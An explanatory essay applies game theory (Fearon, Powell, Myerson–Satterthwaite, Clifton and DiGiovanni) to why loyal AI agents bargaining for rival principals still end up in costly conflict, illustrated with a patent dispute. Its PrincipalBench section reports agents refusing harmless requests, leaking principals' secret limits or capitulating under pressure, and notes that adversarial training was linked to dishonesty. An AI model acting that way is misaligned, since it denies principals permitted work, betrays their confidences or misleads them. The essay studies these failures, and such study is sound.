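# Bargaining and commitment failures among individually aligned AI agents

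## Why is conflict between aligned agents a puzzle?

An AI agent is a software system that acts on someone's behalf, for example by answering a supplier's offer, placing a bid or choosing a route. When agents acting for different people and organisations interact, much of what they do is bargain. Bargaining can fail even when every agent faithfully serves the party that deployed it. The result may be a lawsuit, a price war or something worse, when all the parties would have preferred a settlement they could have had. Economists and political scientists developed most of the theory of such failures before AI agents existed, to explain trials and wars.

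An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An agent is aligned with its principal when it is trying to do what the principal wants. Researchers often call this "intent alignment" because it depends on what the agent is trying to do, not on whether it succeeds. An agent that orders the wrong spare part because it misread a catalogue is therefore still aligned. If it picks a more expensive supplier in return for a favour to itself, it is misaligned, even if the part fits.

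Alignment in this sense is between one agent and its principal, and doesn't require the agent to care about anyone else's interests. If two rival companies each have a perfectly aligned agent, the agents will be rivals too. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) model this situation formally in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. Each principal hands all its decisions to one agent, and the agents then play a game whose outcome affects the principals. The paper distinguishes problems of control, where an agent does not act as its principal would like, from problems of cooperation, where the agents work badly together. In its example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn, worth 6, and a beachfront road, worth 2. If both choose the same route, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or by 2 on the beachfront road. Suppose that both cars drive well and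 that each car's payoffs match its passenger's exactly. The autobahn is then the better choice for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars had instead tossed a coin to decide which took the autobahn and which took the beachfront road, each passenger would have got 4 on average.

### A dispute over an asset worth 100

Suppose companies A and B both claim a patent worth 100 to either of them, and each has handed the dispute to an aligned agent. The agents can settle or go to court, where each side would pay 20 in costs and have an even chance of winning. The numbers come from Fearon's (1995) *Rationalist Explanations for War*, which uses them for two parties who can either divide $100 or fight over it. They also fit a legal dispute, since Fearon notes that his analysis parallels work in law and economics on bargaining before trial.

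What a party expects to get if no settlement is reached is its conflict payoff. For each company that is

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 20 = 30.

A company that cares only about expected money should therefore refuse any settlement worth less than 30 and prefer any settlement worth more. If A gets 55 and B gets 45, both do better than in court. The same is true of every split that gives each company more than 30, and these splits make up the bargaining range. The companies don't have to divide the patent itself, because one can keep it and pay the other.

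Costly conflict is an outcome that every party likes less than some other available outcome. (Whether the principals would have endorsed the fight on reflection is a separate matter.) Before the trial, both parties prefer a 50–50 split to going to court, so moving to the split is a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. After the verdict, the winner has 80 and the loser has lost 20, so the winner would no longer accept the split. But both would still prefer the same verdict without the legal bills, which would leave them with 100 and 0. Economists call such an outcome inefficient *ex post*.

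The range exists even when the parties are not equally strong. Let the asset's value be 1, A's chance of winning be *p*, and the two sides' costs be *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. A's conflict payoff is *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and B's is 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>, so both sides prefer a settlement whenever A's share lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of that interval is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, their combined cost of fighting. If A had an 80 percent chance in court, its conflict payoff would rise to 60 and B's would fall to 0, so the range for A would move up to 60 to 100 but would still be 40 wide.

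A simplified version of the dispute illustrates two more ideas from game theory. Each agent submits one sealed demand, either 40 or 60. If the demands add up to 100 or less, the agents settle and split anything left over equally. If they add up to more, the companies go to court. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 40** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
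| **A demands 60** | 60, 40 | 30, 30 |

A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against what the other player is doing. If B demands 60, A's best response is to demand 40, which is more than the 30 it would get in court. If B demands 40, A's best response is to demand 60. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player can gain by changing only its own. This example has an equilibrium in which A demands 60 and B demands 40, and another in which the amounts are swapped.

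An equilibrium can be far worse for every player than another possible outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each player gets 99 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 100 and its partner gets 0. The only Nash equilibrium leaves both with 1. Sourbut and colleagues prove that there are two-player, two-action games in which every agent is perfectly aligned and plays a perfect best response, yet the only equilibrium forfeits almost the whole difference between the best and worst possible payoffs. Such agents lack the ability to cooperate *as a group*. Sourbut and colleagues measure this ability by the welfare the agents achieve together, and leave open whether it comes from commitments, communication, norms or institutions. Their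 measure can therefore detect a failure without explaining it, and the explanations come mostly from the literature on war.

### Why would rational parties burn 40?

Wars are costly but keep happening, and Fearon groups the explanations into three kinds. Leaders may be irrational and neglect the costs, they may enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the costs, or they may be rational, consider the costs, and still end up fighting. He examines only the last kind, though he thinks leaders who escape the costs matter a great deal in practice.

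The explanations he leaves aside have close counterparts among AI agents. A leader who overlooks the costs of war resembles an agent that is not competent enough to recognize its principal's interests, and a leader who profits while others pay resembles a misaligned agent. Neither explanation applies to agents that are competent and aligned, which makes conflict between them puzzling in a way that conflict between misaligned agents is not. Each company's agent cares only about its own company's money, and both agents know that a trial will waste 40 and that a 50–50 split would avoid it. The puzzle is why they would ever go to trial.

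A company that sues expects 30, while a company that drops its claim gets nothing. But a 50–50 split is better than suing for both sides, so an explanation of the lawsuit has to show what keeps them from settling. Political scientists have often explained wars as gambles whose expected gains exceed their expected losses, and Fearon objects that this comparison also omits the settlement. He makes the same complaint about the familiar argument that wars occur because no authority above the states prevents them. The lack of such an authority may explain why states are able to fight, but not why they would choose to when a bargain would leave both better off.

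His proof that a bargaining range exists rests on three assumptions, and a sceptic might explain conflict by rejecting one of them. The first is that each side has one true probability of winning, and that rational parties know such a probability exists even when their estimates of it differ. The second is that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, so a certain 50 is at least as good as an even chance of 100 or nothing. The third is that the parties can divide what they are disputing finely enough to land inside the range. An issue with only two possible outcomes, such as which of two princes takes a throne, might leave no acceptable compromise, but he doubts that this explains many wars, since states can usually pay each other or bring in other issues.

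Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the range still exists without the assumptions about gambling and divisibility. Suppose that the companies cannot share the patent and that neither has cash to pay the other. They can still toss a coin for it. Each side then has the same chance of winning as in court and saves the 20 it would have spent on the lawsuit, so each expects 50 instead of 30. Even a party that loves risk should agree, because it gets the same gamble without the legal costs. But the loser of the toss holds nothing and still expects 30 from a lawsuit, so it sues. The toss would work if both sides had bound themselves beforehand to accept the result, as parties do in binding arbitration. Powell concludes that indivisibility is not a separate cause of conflict and that the real obstacle is the parties' inability to commit. Some accounts still treat it as separate.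 For example, *Conflict*, a section of the textbook *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, lists indivisibility alongside power shifts and information problems as a factor that might lead AI agents to fight instead of negotiating. Powell's treatment seems better wherever the parties can draw lots.

That leaves three explanations for a trial that both companies would rather avoid:

- **Private information:** one side knows something about its strength, costs or willingness to fight that the other cannot see, so the other may rationally gamble on a hard offer that turns out to be too hard.
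- **Commitment inability:** both sides would sign a peaceful agreement, but at least one would later gain by breaking it and they have no means of making it binding.
- **Miscoordination:** the parties aim at different settlements or misjudge each other's strategies, as when both agents demand 60.

A party may also not find conflict costly at all, perhaps out of spite or because it would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept less than it asked for. Then no settlement would leave both sides better off than conflict, so there is no inefficiency to explain.

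### How complete is the list?

Fearon found only two mechanisms convincing, private information and commitment problems. Clifton adds a third, miscoordination, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, a post in the series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022). AGIs, or artificial general intelligences, are AI systems with broad abilities at or above the human level. Clifton attributes the difference to Fearon's assumption that parties will play an efficient equilibrium if one is available. Clifton assumes only that each agent maximises expected utility, which means that it picks the action with the best average result by its own values, weighted by its own beliefs about what will happen. This doesn't guarantee that two agents' beliefs about each other are correct.

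Clifton claims that for such agents the list is complete, apart from a few cases he considers implausible. His informal argument starts by separating conflicts that can occur in a Nash equilibrium from those that cannot. In a Nash equilibrium, the agents know each other's strategies, though perhaps not each other's private information, and respond optimally.

For equilibrium play without private information, Clifton relies on a theorem that Kalai and colleagues published in 2010. It concerns players who can make conditional commitments, which are binding promises whose content depends on what the other side does or has committed to do, and who can also randomise jointly, for instance by tossing a coin that both watch. Such players can reach in equilibrium any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. In the patent dispute, each agent might bind itself to accept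 50 if the other has bound itself to accept 50, and to sue otherwise. Neither then gains by changing its commitment. So if *every* equilibrium of a dispute is inefficient, either the players cannot commit, or the asset is indivisible and they cannot randomise over who gets it.

When the parties have private information, conflict can occur in equilibrium even if commitments and coin tosses are available. An agent that does not know how strong its opponent is must trade off a better deal against a higher risk of a fight, and its best choice will often carry some risk. Clifton adds that the information has to stay hidden. If the parties were able and willing to reveal it, peaceful equilibria would become possible again, so explaining conflict this way also requires explaining why they can't or won't reveal it.

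In the remaining equilibrium case, the agents might settle into a bad equilibrium although a good one is available. If the patent game allowed a third demand, 80, both agents might choose it and the companies would go to court. Neither agent could have done better by demanding 60 or 40, since the total would still have exceeded 100. Suing is therefore a stable outcome, as are the 60–40 settlements. Clifton thinks agents are unlikely to coordinate on an equilibrium and yet pick an inefficient one. Powell also considers this a weak answer to the puzzle unless a convincing theory explains why players would select the bad equilibrium.

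Outside equilibrium, at least one agent has misjudged what the other will do. In the earlier game with demands of 40 and 60, if A's agent believes that B will demand 40 with probability *q*, demanding 60 earns A an average of 60*q* + 30(1 − *q*), and demanding 40 earns 50*q* + 40(1 − *q*). The higher demand is better whenever *q* is above one half. If each agent thinks the other is more likely to demand 40 than 60, both demand 60 and each company ends up with 30. Both agents were trying to settle, and each made the best choice given what it believed. This kind of miscoordination can happen without hidden facts about the case or any doubt that a signed settlement would hold.

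In the last and strangest case, an agent might choose a strategy that rules out a good outcome against *any* opponent. Clifton imagines a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other's code, with an extra move that either player can use to punish the other, leaving them worse off than under mutual defection. A program that always defects rules out mutual cooperation, while one that cooperates with programs that will cooperate back keeps it possible. When such conditional commitments are available, the only reason to choose unconditional defection is a fear that the opponent punishes would-be cooperators but merely defects against defectors. It is hard to see why an agent would expect this, but one that did could still be maximising expected utility.

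The argument divides conflicts into those that can and cannot happen in equilibrium, which covers every case by construction, and its steps about commitment and private information rest on established results. It is weaker where it dismisses the remaining explanations, particularly bad equilibria, because bad conventions can be stable. Two agents that had learned to negotiate from the same record of bitterly fought disputes might well both open at 80, each correctly expecting the other to do the same. The argument is also unclear about indivisibility. Clifton says in a footnote that rational agents who fight over an indivisible issue are not behaving inefficiently, but his appendix lists indivisibility without randomisation among the causes of inefficient conflict. Powell's coin toss suggests that the difference depends on whether the parties have a lottery they could use.

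The argument also covers only agents that maximise expected utility. A real agent that misreads an offer or loses track of a long negotiation can end up in court for reasons that are not on the list, much as Fearon's irrational leaders can end up at war. How rational agents calculate expected utility also makes some difference. Clifton gives the example of evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Such an agent cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a sufficiently similar opponent, whereas an agent that counts only the effects its choice causes would defect. He expects such differences to change how often conflicts occur but not the list of causes. He also concedes that defining conflict as inefficiency does not single out the especially bad cases. The definition covers two agents that settle but carelessly waste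 1 of the 100 as well as two agents that start a war.

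## How does private information lead faithful agents into conflict?

In the patent dispute so far, both agents knew that each company had an even chance in court. Suppose instead that B has private information, because only B knows whether it holds strong evidence. With strong evidence, B wins 70 percent of the time, and without it 30 percent. After legal costs of 20, a strong B expects 50 from a trial and a weak B expects 10, so neither will settle for less. A expects only 10 from a trial against a strong B, but 50 against a weak one.

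### The gamble in a low offer

Suppose A's agent makes a single offer, and B's agent accepts it unless B would do better in court. Only offers of 10 and 50 are worth considering, because anything in between gives a weak B more than it needs and a strong B would still refuse. Offering 50 settles with either kind of B and leaves A with 50. Offering 10 settles with a weak B and leaves A with 90, but a strong B refuses and goes to court, where A expects 10.

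If A's agent thinks that B is weak with probability *w*, the low offer is worth

90*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 10 + 80*w*,

which is more than 50 whenever *w* is above one half. At 60 percent, A expects 58 from the low offer and 50 from the high one. A's agent should therefore make the low offer, and it serves its principal well by doing so. But in 40 percent of cases B turns out to be strong and the companies spend 40 on a trial, so the expected waste is 16. B's average payoff falls from 50 to 26. Of the 24 that B loses, A gains 8 and the lawyers get the rest.

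Each of these trials is a costly conflict. A and a strong B would both have preferred a settlement that left A with 45 and gave B 55. A's agent doesn't offer that because it can't tell whether B is strong or weak, and B's agent can't settle the question by saying that its case is strong. If A answered every such claim with an offer of 50, a weak B would gain 40 by making the same claim. A's agent therefore has to ignore the claim even when it is true. Fearon called this gain from lying an incentive to misrepresent, and he regarded it as the reason ordinary diplomacy often fails to resolve disagreements about strength.

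DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, give the general condition for a similar example about two countries, which they adapt from a model of war by Slantchev and Tarar. Write *p*<sub>S</sub> and *p*<sub>W</sub> for the chances that a strong and a weak B would win. A makes the low offer whenever it thinks the probability that B is strong is below

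(*p*<sub>S</sub> − *p*<sub>W</sub>) / (*p*<sub>S</sub> − *p*<sub>W</sub> + *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>).

With the numbers above, this fraction is 0.4/0.8, or one half. The numerator is what A saves by making a low offer to a weak B. The two costs added in the denominator are what A loses by making that offer to a strong B, since a settlement would have let A keep what both sides saved by avoiding a trial. A is therefore more willing to risk a trial when trials cost less. If a trial cost each company only 5, A would make the low offer unless it was more than 80 percent sure that B was strong. If it cost each company 30, A would make the low offer only if it was less than 40 percent sure that B was strong.

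Some early evidence suggests that learned agents can bargain too hard. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a 2017 experiment in which Lewis and colleagues used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach an agent to negotiate without knowing what the other side valued. The agent failed to reach agreement with humans more often than a model that only imitated human negotiators. The gamble described above would lead to this result, but clumsy negotiating could also explain it.

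### Would a better bargaining procedure help?

In this dispute, a rule that always divided the money equally would keep the companies out of court, and both could accept it. A would get 50 instead of the 34 it expects from a trial, and B would get at least what it expects from a trial, whether strong or weak. Trials happen because A's agent is free to choose the offer and does better on average by making one that risks a trial. But Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no procedure can prevent every failure in a closely related problem.

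Their problem concerns a sale. Suppose that A owns the patent beyond dispute and B would like to buy it. The theorem has these conditions:

- Each side knows what the patent is worth to itself and sees the other's valuation as an independent random draw from a continuous range, with positive probability density throughout. The two ranges overlap.
- Both sides are risk-neutral, and the value of an extra unit of money doesn't depend on who has the patent.
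- Participation is voluntary, so neither side, knowing its own valuation, may expect to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the deal subsidises it.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which A sells the patent to B exactly when B values it more than A does. Under any procedure, either some worthwhile sales fail or at least one party would prefer not to take part.

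The proof uses the revelation principle to cover every possible bargaining procedure. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, we can imagine a coordinator who asks both sides for their valuations and then plays the game as they would have played it. Neither side has a reason to lie, because a lie would only make the coordinator play a strategy that the side could have chosen in the original game but had no reason to prefer. The proof therefore only needs to consider procedures in which both sides report honestly.

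Getting honest reports from both sides can require an outside subsidy. B can be induced to report honestly if the price doesn't depend on its report, for example if B pays whatever the patent is worth to A. A will be honest too if it receives whatever the patent is worth to B. If A values the patent at 40 and B values it at 70, B pays 40, A receives 70, and a third party has to supply the other 30. When both valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the shortfall averages 16.7, which equals the average gain from trading whenever B values the patent more than A does. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

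Chatterjee and Samuelson had already studied a simple procedure, often called a double auction, that does as well as any procedure can in this uniform case. Each side names a price at the same time. If B's bid is at least as high as A's asking price, they trade at the average of the two, and otherwise A keeps the patent. In equilibrium both sides shade their prices:

A asks ⅔*v*<sub>A</sub> + 25, and B bids ⅔*v*<sub>B</sub> + 8⅓,

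where *v*<sub>A</sub> and *v*<sub>B</sub> are their true valuations. If the patent is worth 40 to A and 60 to B, A asks for 51.7 and B bids 48.3. There is no sale, although one would have created a gain of 20. The agents trade only when B's valuation is higher by at least 25, which happens in 56 percent of the cases in which they should trade. Because the deals they miss are the least valuable ones, the auction still yields 27/32, or about 84 percent, of the possible gains.

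The theorem rules out capturing all the gains from trade, but the loss may be modest. A fixed price of 50, which each side can take or leave, gives neither side a reason to lie and captures 75 percent of the gains in the same example. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that the loss is at most half whenever the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. The comparison with conflict is limited, though, because a failed sale leaves A with its patent and B with its money, while companies whose settlement talks fail must also pay for a trial.

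Some of the conditions matter a great deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a counterexample with only two possible valuations on each side. If the object is worth 1 or 4 to the seller and 0 or 3 to the buyer, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. Garratt and Pycia argue in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade becomes possible if the parties are sufficiently averse to risk, or if their wealth affects their choices enough. Lecture notes from Ohio State University show that efficient trade is also possible in the uniform case if each side starts with half of the object. Both sides report a valuation, and whoever reports more buys the other's half for a third of the higher report. This rule is efficient, voluntary and honest because neither side knows in advance whether it will buy or sell, so neither knows which way to exaggerate. Two companies that co-owned a patent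 could use the same rule.

### Why a loyal agent conceals

An agent that told the other side everything would often betray its principal. Suppose A thinks there is only a 40 percent chance that B's case is weak. A then offers 50, which a weak B accepts for a case worth 10 in court. If B's agent admitted the weakness, A would offer 10. The admission would cost B 40 and would not prevent a trial, since the agents were going to settle anyway. Similarly, a seller's agent that reveals its lowest acceptable price can expect to receive exactly that price. An aligned agent in either position should keep this information private, and its principal will usually have told it to.

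In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested language models on PrincipalBench, a benchmark that gives a model a briefing from its principal, including facts and limits it must not disclose, and then has it talk to a counterparty who probes and applies pressure. The test items fall into six groups, each built around a different failure. Li works at Pine AI, which sells an agent for handling phone disputes.

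| Cell | How the agent fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Reveals a withheld fact | Tells a car buyer that the seller would take $12,000 |
| Capitulation | Gives up the principal's position under pressure | Accepts $11,500 when the buyer threatens to leave |
| Posture | Hints that the principal is eager or flexible | Remarks that the seller seems motivated |
| Authoring | Puts the secret or concession in a document | Writes the minimum price into a listing |
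| Moderation | Exposes a third party's confidences | Narrows down who reported a colleague to company security |
| Sanity | Refuses a harmless request | Won't pass on the principal's bread recipe |

The Sanity cell stops a model from scoring well by refusing everything. The main comparison ran 13 models on 36 of the benchmark's 75 items under three conditions, with five repetitions. In the first condition, the model got only the briefing. In the second, Li and Shi added seven rules for loyal behaviour, such as treating the counterparty as an adversarial stranger and never making an offer at the principal's private limit. In the third, they also labelled each message to show whether the agent was talking to its principal or to someone else. A program searched the transcripts for withheld facts, and language-model judges looked for other failures.

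Nine models failed in 19.5 percent of cases or fewer, GLM-4.6 failed in 46 percent, and GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed in between 54 and 75 percent. The judges flagged a refusal of a legitimate request in 67 percent of the three worst models' conversations, while the program found a leak in only 3 percent. For the nine better models, the judges flagged a refusal in 14 percent of conversations and the program found a leak in 12 percent. Those nine gave away a private limit, such as a lowest price, in only 2 percent. They did worse on 24 fresh items, leaking something in 18 percent of conversations and a private limit in 9 percent.

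The loyalty rules cut Qwen3-32B's failures from 25 to 12 percent in one set of runs, but they made no significant difference across the nine better models and made the over-refusing ones worse. Li and Shi conclude that leaking and over-refusing trade off against each other, and that this is probably a structural limit. I'm less confident in this conclusion because their controls mostly involve training two small models, and the judge found no failures by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in one condition of a single run.

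The counterparties were also language models, which may be easier to resist than people. Without a test of the same models in ordinary conversation, it is unclear whether the models that refuse too often are confused by dealing with two parties or are cautious everywhere.

Training an agent to be guarded may also make it less honest. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's published account of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that training the previous version in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents contributed to dishonest behaviour. Dropping this training made the new model more honest, but also easier to scam and worse at negotiating good deals.

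PrincipalBench measures loyalty and doesn't record whether a worthwhile deal fell through. A seller's agent that holds out for more than the seller's minimum passes the test even if the buyer walks away but would have paid a lower price that was still above that minimum. Higher scores would therefore show that agents protect their principals better, but not that fewer negotiations fail. Failures could well be more common among agents whose limits are harder to infer.

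### Could the agents simply show their information?

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem also assumes that the players cannot prove their valuations to each other, as the notes from Ohio State University make explicit. Software agents might be able to do so by opening their files, or even their own code, to inspection. A strong B could then offer evidence of its strength instead of only claiming it.

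Economists argue that the mere possibility of proof can be enough to reveal private information. This argument, called unravelling, goes back to papers that Grossman and Milgrom published in 1981. Suppose B can withhold its evidence but cannot fake it, and A knows this. Suppose also that once A knows B's strength, the companies settle and share the saved legal costs equally, so that a strong B gets 70 and a weak B gets 30. A strong B would get at most 50 by staying silent, so it shows its evidence. A can then infer that a silent B is weak, so a weak B gains nothing by staying silent.

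The argument also works with many levels of strength. Suppose B's chance of winning could be 70, 60, 50, 40 or 30 percent. A B with 70 percent would prove it, so the strongest B that might stay silent would have 60 percent. That B would also rather prove its strength than let A assume it is weaker. The same reasoning applies to 50 and then to 40, so only a B with 30 percent has no reason to speak. A therefore learns B's chance of winning even when B stays silent, and no longer takes the gamble that led to trials.

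Unravelling can fail for several reasons. If A isn't sure that B is *able* to prove its strength, B's silence may only mean that it can't. If proof is expensive, a moderately strong B may not bother. B also has to gain from disclosure. In the original version of the dispute, A makes a final offer. If a strong B proved its strength, A would offer exactly 50, which B could expect from a trial anyway. A would keep all the savings from avoiding a trial, so B would gain nothing by opening its files.

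*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies situations of this kind, in which the informed party does not favour full disclosure because the other side would use the information to offer it only the least it would accept. The paper finds that the informed party can do about as well by disclosing evidence voluntarily as by committing in advance to a policy on what to reveal. But in some equilibria it does worse than if it had no evidence to show. For example, suppose A would offer 50 to an opponent of unknown strength. Once reliable proof is available, a weak B does worse, because A can infer from B's silence that it is weak and offer less.

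Evidence may also reveal something the other side could exploit. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, one country could prove its military strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also learn the location of its weak point. Its rival won't attack at random, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one, but it would attack if it knew where the weak point was. The strong country therefore refuses inspection and the two go to war. In the patent dispute, B's best evidence might be laboratory records that also describe an unreleased product. If A could use them to do 30 worth of damage, a strong B that disclosed them would get 70 − 30 = 40, less than the 50 it expects in court. If B could show the evidence without revealing the product, the unravelling argument would apply again. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that AI agents may face similar problems,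 for example if disclosure means sharing an entire neural network that has no clearly separate parts.

Their remedy is to disclose information only to a party that has committed not to exploit it. B's agent would open the records if and only if A's agent had committed to pay 70 if they showed a strong case and 30 if they showed a weak one, and not to use the product design. Neither company would then need to go to court. B couldn't collect 70 with a weak case, because the payment would depend on the records, not on what B said about them.

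In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) generalize this. Each player submits a device that reads the other players' devices and determines both what to disclose and how to act. If all the devices match an agreed set, they share the players' private information and carry out the agreed plan. If one player submits a different device, the others withhold their information from that player and punish it. Withholding is essential because the punishment may work only while the punished player is uncertain about the others' information. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support, in equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could expect to secure against punishment, whatever its private information. These can include efficient outcomes that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem would otherwise rule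 out, because players who can check each other's information don't need to be rewarded for reporting it honestly.

The result assumes that players can prove their private information in full and cannot falsify it, that they start from the same probabilities about what that information might be, and that they have a source of randomness they all trust. Most importantly, it assumes they can make binding commitments that depend on each other's commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor current AI systems have these abilities to the necessary degree, and present the result as an ideal to aim for.

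It also shows only that an efficient equilibrium exists. Clifton infers that agents who don't disclose conditionally must be unable to. That seems too quick, because many deals can be equilibria, and the agents may want different ones. If A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B is weak, efficient deals that both sides prefer to a trial can give A anything from 34 to 74 on average. Sharing the savings equally gives A 54, which is less than the 58 it expects from the low offer. A's faithful agent might therefore reject equal sharing and hold out for more of the savings. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that agents would still have to coordinate on one of several efficient and arguably fair outcomes.

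Letting another agent read one's code to check a commitment may also expose the secret that the commitment is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents in a secure box, where the copies could inspect each other fully but send out only what the commitments allowed. If a copy tried to transmit anything else, the box would delete everything inside. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that separately built agents may implement their commitments in incompatible ways. Until A's agent can show that its promise is binding, a loyal agent for B has good reason to withhold the laboratory records.

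## Why can agents that all want peace fail to bind themselves to it?

Suppose the agents for both companies in the patent dispute know how strong the case is and what a trial costs, and both prefer to settle. They can still end up in court if one of them would later gain by breaking the settlement and the other expects this. This problem is called commitment inability. Two companies in the same country can usually avoid it by signing a contract that a court will enforce. States have no court above them, and AI agents may not have one either when they deal anonymously, across borders, or on terms that a judge couldn't check. Suppose also that nobody will enforce a promise not to sue.

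### A promise that neither side gains by keeping

The simplest case is a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. Suppose the company that sues first can choose a friendly court, where it wins 80 percent of the time. If both sue on the same day, each has an even chance of winning, as before. The agents have agreed to split the 100 equally and not to sue. If one company breaks the agreement alone, it expects 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60, and the other expects 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0.

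| | B holds back | B sues |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| **A sues** | 60, 0 | 30, 30 |

A gains 10 by suing if B holds back, and 30 if B sues. A's agent therefore sues regardless of what it expects B to do, B's agent reasons the same way, and each company gets 30. Even if both agents promised to hold back, the payoffs in the table stay the same. Alignment doesn't help either, because a faithful agent will pursue the extra 10 for its principal.

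Fearon gives the general condition. Let the asset's value be 1, and let *p*<sub>f</sub> be A's chance of winning if A strikes first and *p*<sub>s</sub> its chance if B does. A settlement that gives A a share *x* can hold without enforcement only if *x* is at least *p*<sub>f</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub>, since otherwise A would strike, and at most *p*<sub>s</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, since otherwise B would. No share meets both conditions when

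*p*<sub>f</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub> > *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

In the example, the advantage of suing first is 0.6 and the combined cost is 0.4. If the first to sue won only 60 percent of the time, the advantage would be 0.2, and any split that gave each company at least 40 would hold.

Fearon doubts that striking first is often valuable enough to rule out every stable settlement. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, but they had been living at peace with the same weapons. Fearon thinks it more plausible that this advantage narrows the range of stable settlements, which makes private information and other causes of conflict harder to overcome.

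Players who expect to meet again can often cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each can punish a betrayal in the next round. This fails if the first betrayal leaves the victim unable to retaliate. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers both prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can deter this by threatening to retaliate later, because the victim would be dead. Repeated dealings would similarly do little to protect a company that one lost lawsuit would bankrupt.

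### A coin toss that the loser ignores

Powell's coin toss for an indivisible patent fails in a similar way. Before the toss, each company sincerely wants the result to bind them both. Afterwards, the loser does better by suing, so the winner has to defend the patent in court anyway.

A growing literature traces some territorial and ethnic conflicts to places that the parties regard as indivisible, such as holy sites. Powell responds that the real obstacle is commitment. If he is right, mediators in such disputes need a way to hold the loser to the result of a lottery, or of whatever other procedure the parties choose, rather than a way to divide the site.

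### When one side is getting stronger

Now suppose the patent earns 100 in each of three years, and a trial decides who owns it for all remaining years. This year each company has an even chance of winning. From next year on, A's chance is 90 percent, perhaps because of a change in the law that both agents can foresee. A trial still costs each company 20, and A's agent makes the offers.

If B sues now, it expects 0.5 × 300 − 20 = 130. If it waits a year, it can sue only over the remaining 200, and it expects 0.1 × 200 − 20 = 0, so A will have no need to concede anything after the first year. A can give B at most the 100 that the patent earns this year, which is less than 130, so B sues now. A also expects 130 from the trial, and the companies waste 40 between them. Both would have preferred a binding agreement that gave B a total between 130 and 170 over the three years, such as an even split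 of 150 each.

A's agent can promise to share the later income, but keeping the promise next year would cost its principal money and gain it nothing. B's agent knows this without doubting A's honesty or suspecting a hidden motive. Fearon stresses that the declining side fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects an attack.

B cannot commit itself either. If B could bind itself to sue next year unless A paid 35, A would pay, since that would leave A with 165 instead of the 160 it expects from a trial. B would then get 135 in total and would have no reason to sue now. But next year B would rather accept 1 than sue for an expected 0, so A has no reason to believe the threat.

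The trial also depends on A being short of cash. If A could borrow 35 against its future income and pay B 135 this year, B would settle without relying on a promise. A would instead have to persuade a lender that it will repay, which may be easier if the lender can seize something when A fails to pay.

Whether B sues now also depends on who makes the offers later. Powell shows that conflict is unavoidable when the amount the rising side can secure by fighting grows by more than peace would save. A can secure 130 by suing now and 160 by suing next year, a gain of 30, while peace saves 40, so conflict is avoidable here if B can bargain well enough later. A trial next year would again waste 40. If B's agent made the offers, it could claim all of that 40 for B, bringing B's total to 140. If the companies shared the 40 equally, B would get only 120 in total and would still sue now. If A were certain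 to win from next year, it could secure 180 by waiting, and B could get at most 20 after this year. B would then sue now no matter who made the offers.

In Fearon's own model the dispute never ends, and each side values the next period at a fraction δ of the present one. If A's chance of winning rises from *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>2</sub> after the first period, B fights at once when

δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)².

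If A and B are equally likely to win now, the cost is 0.2 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is only 0.002, and B fights if A's chance will rise above about 56 percent. The cost has little effect because B bears it once, while the result lasts forever. Powell's version assumes that fighting permanently destroys part of what is in dispute. If it destroys a fifth, even very patient parties fight only if A's chance will rise from 50 to more than 75 percent. Small shifts in power are therefore most dangerous when a fight is quick and does little damage compared with the value of what it settles.

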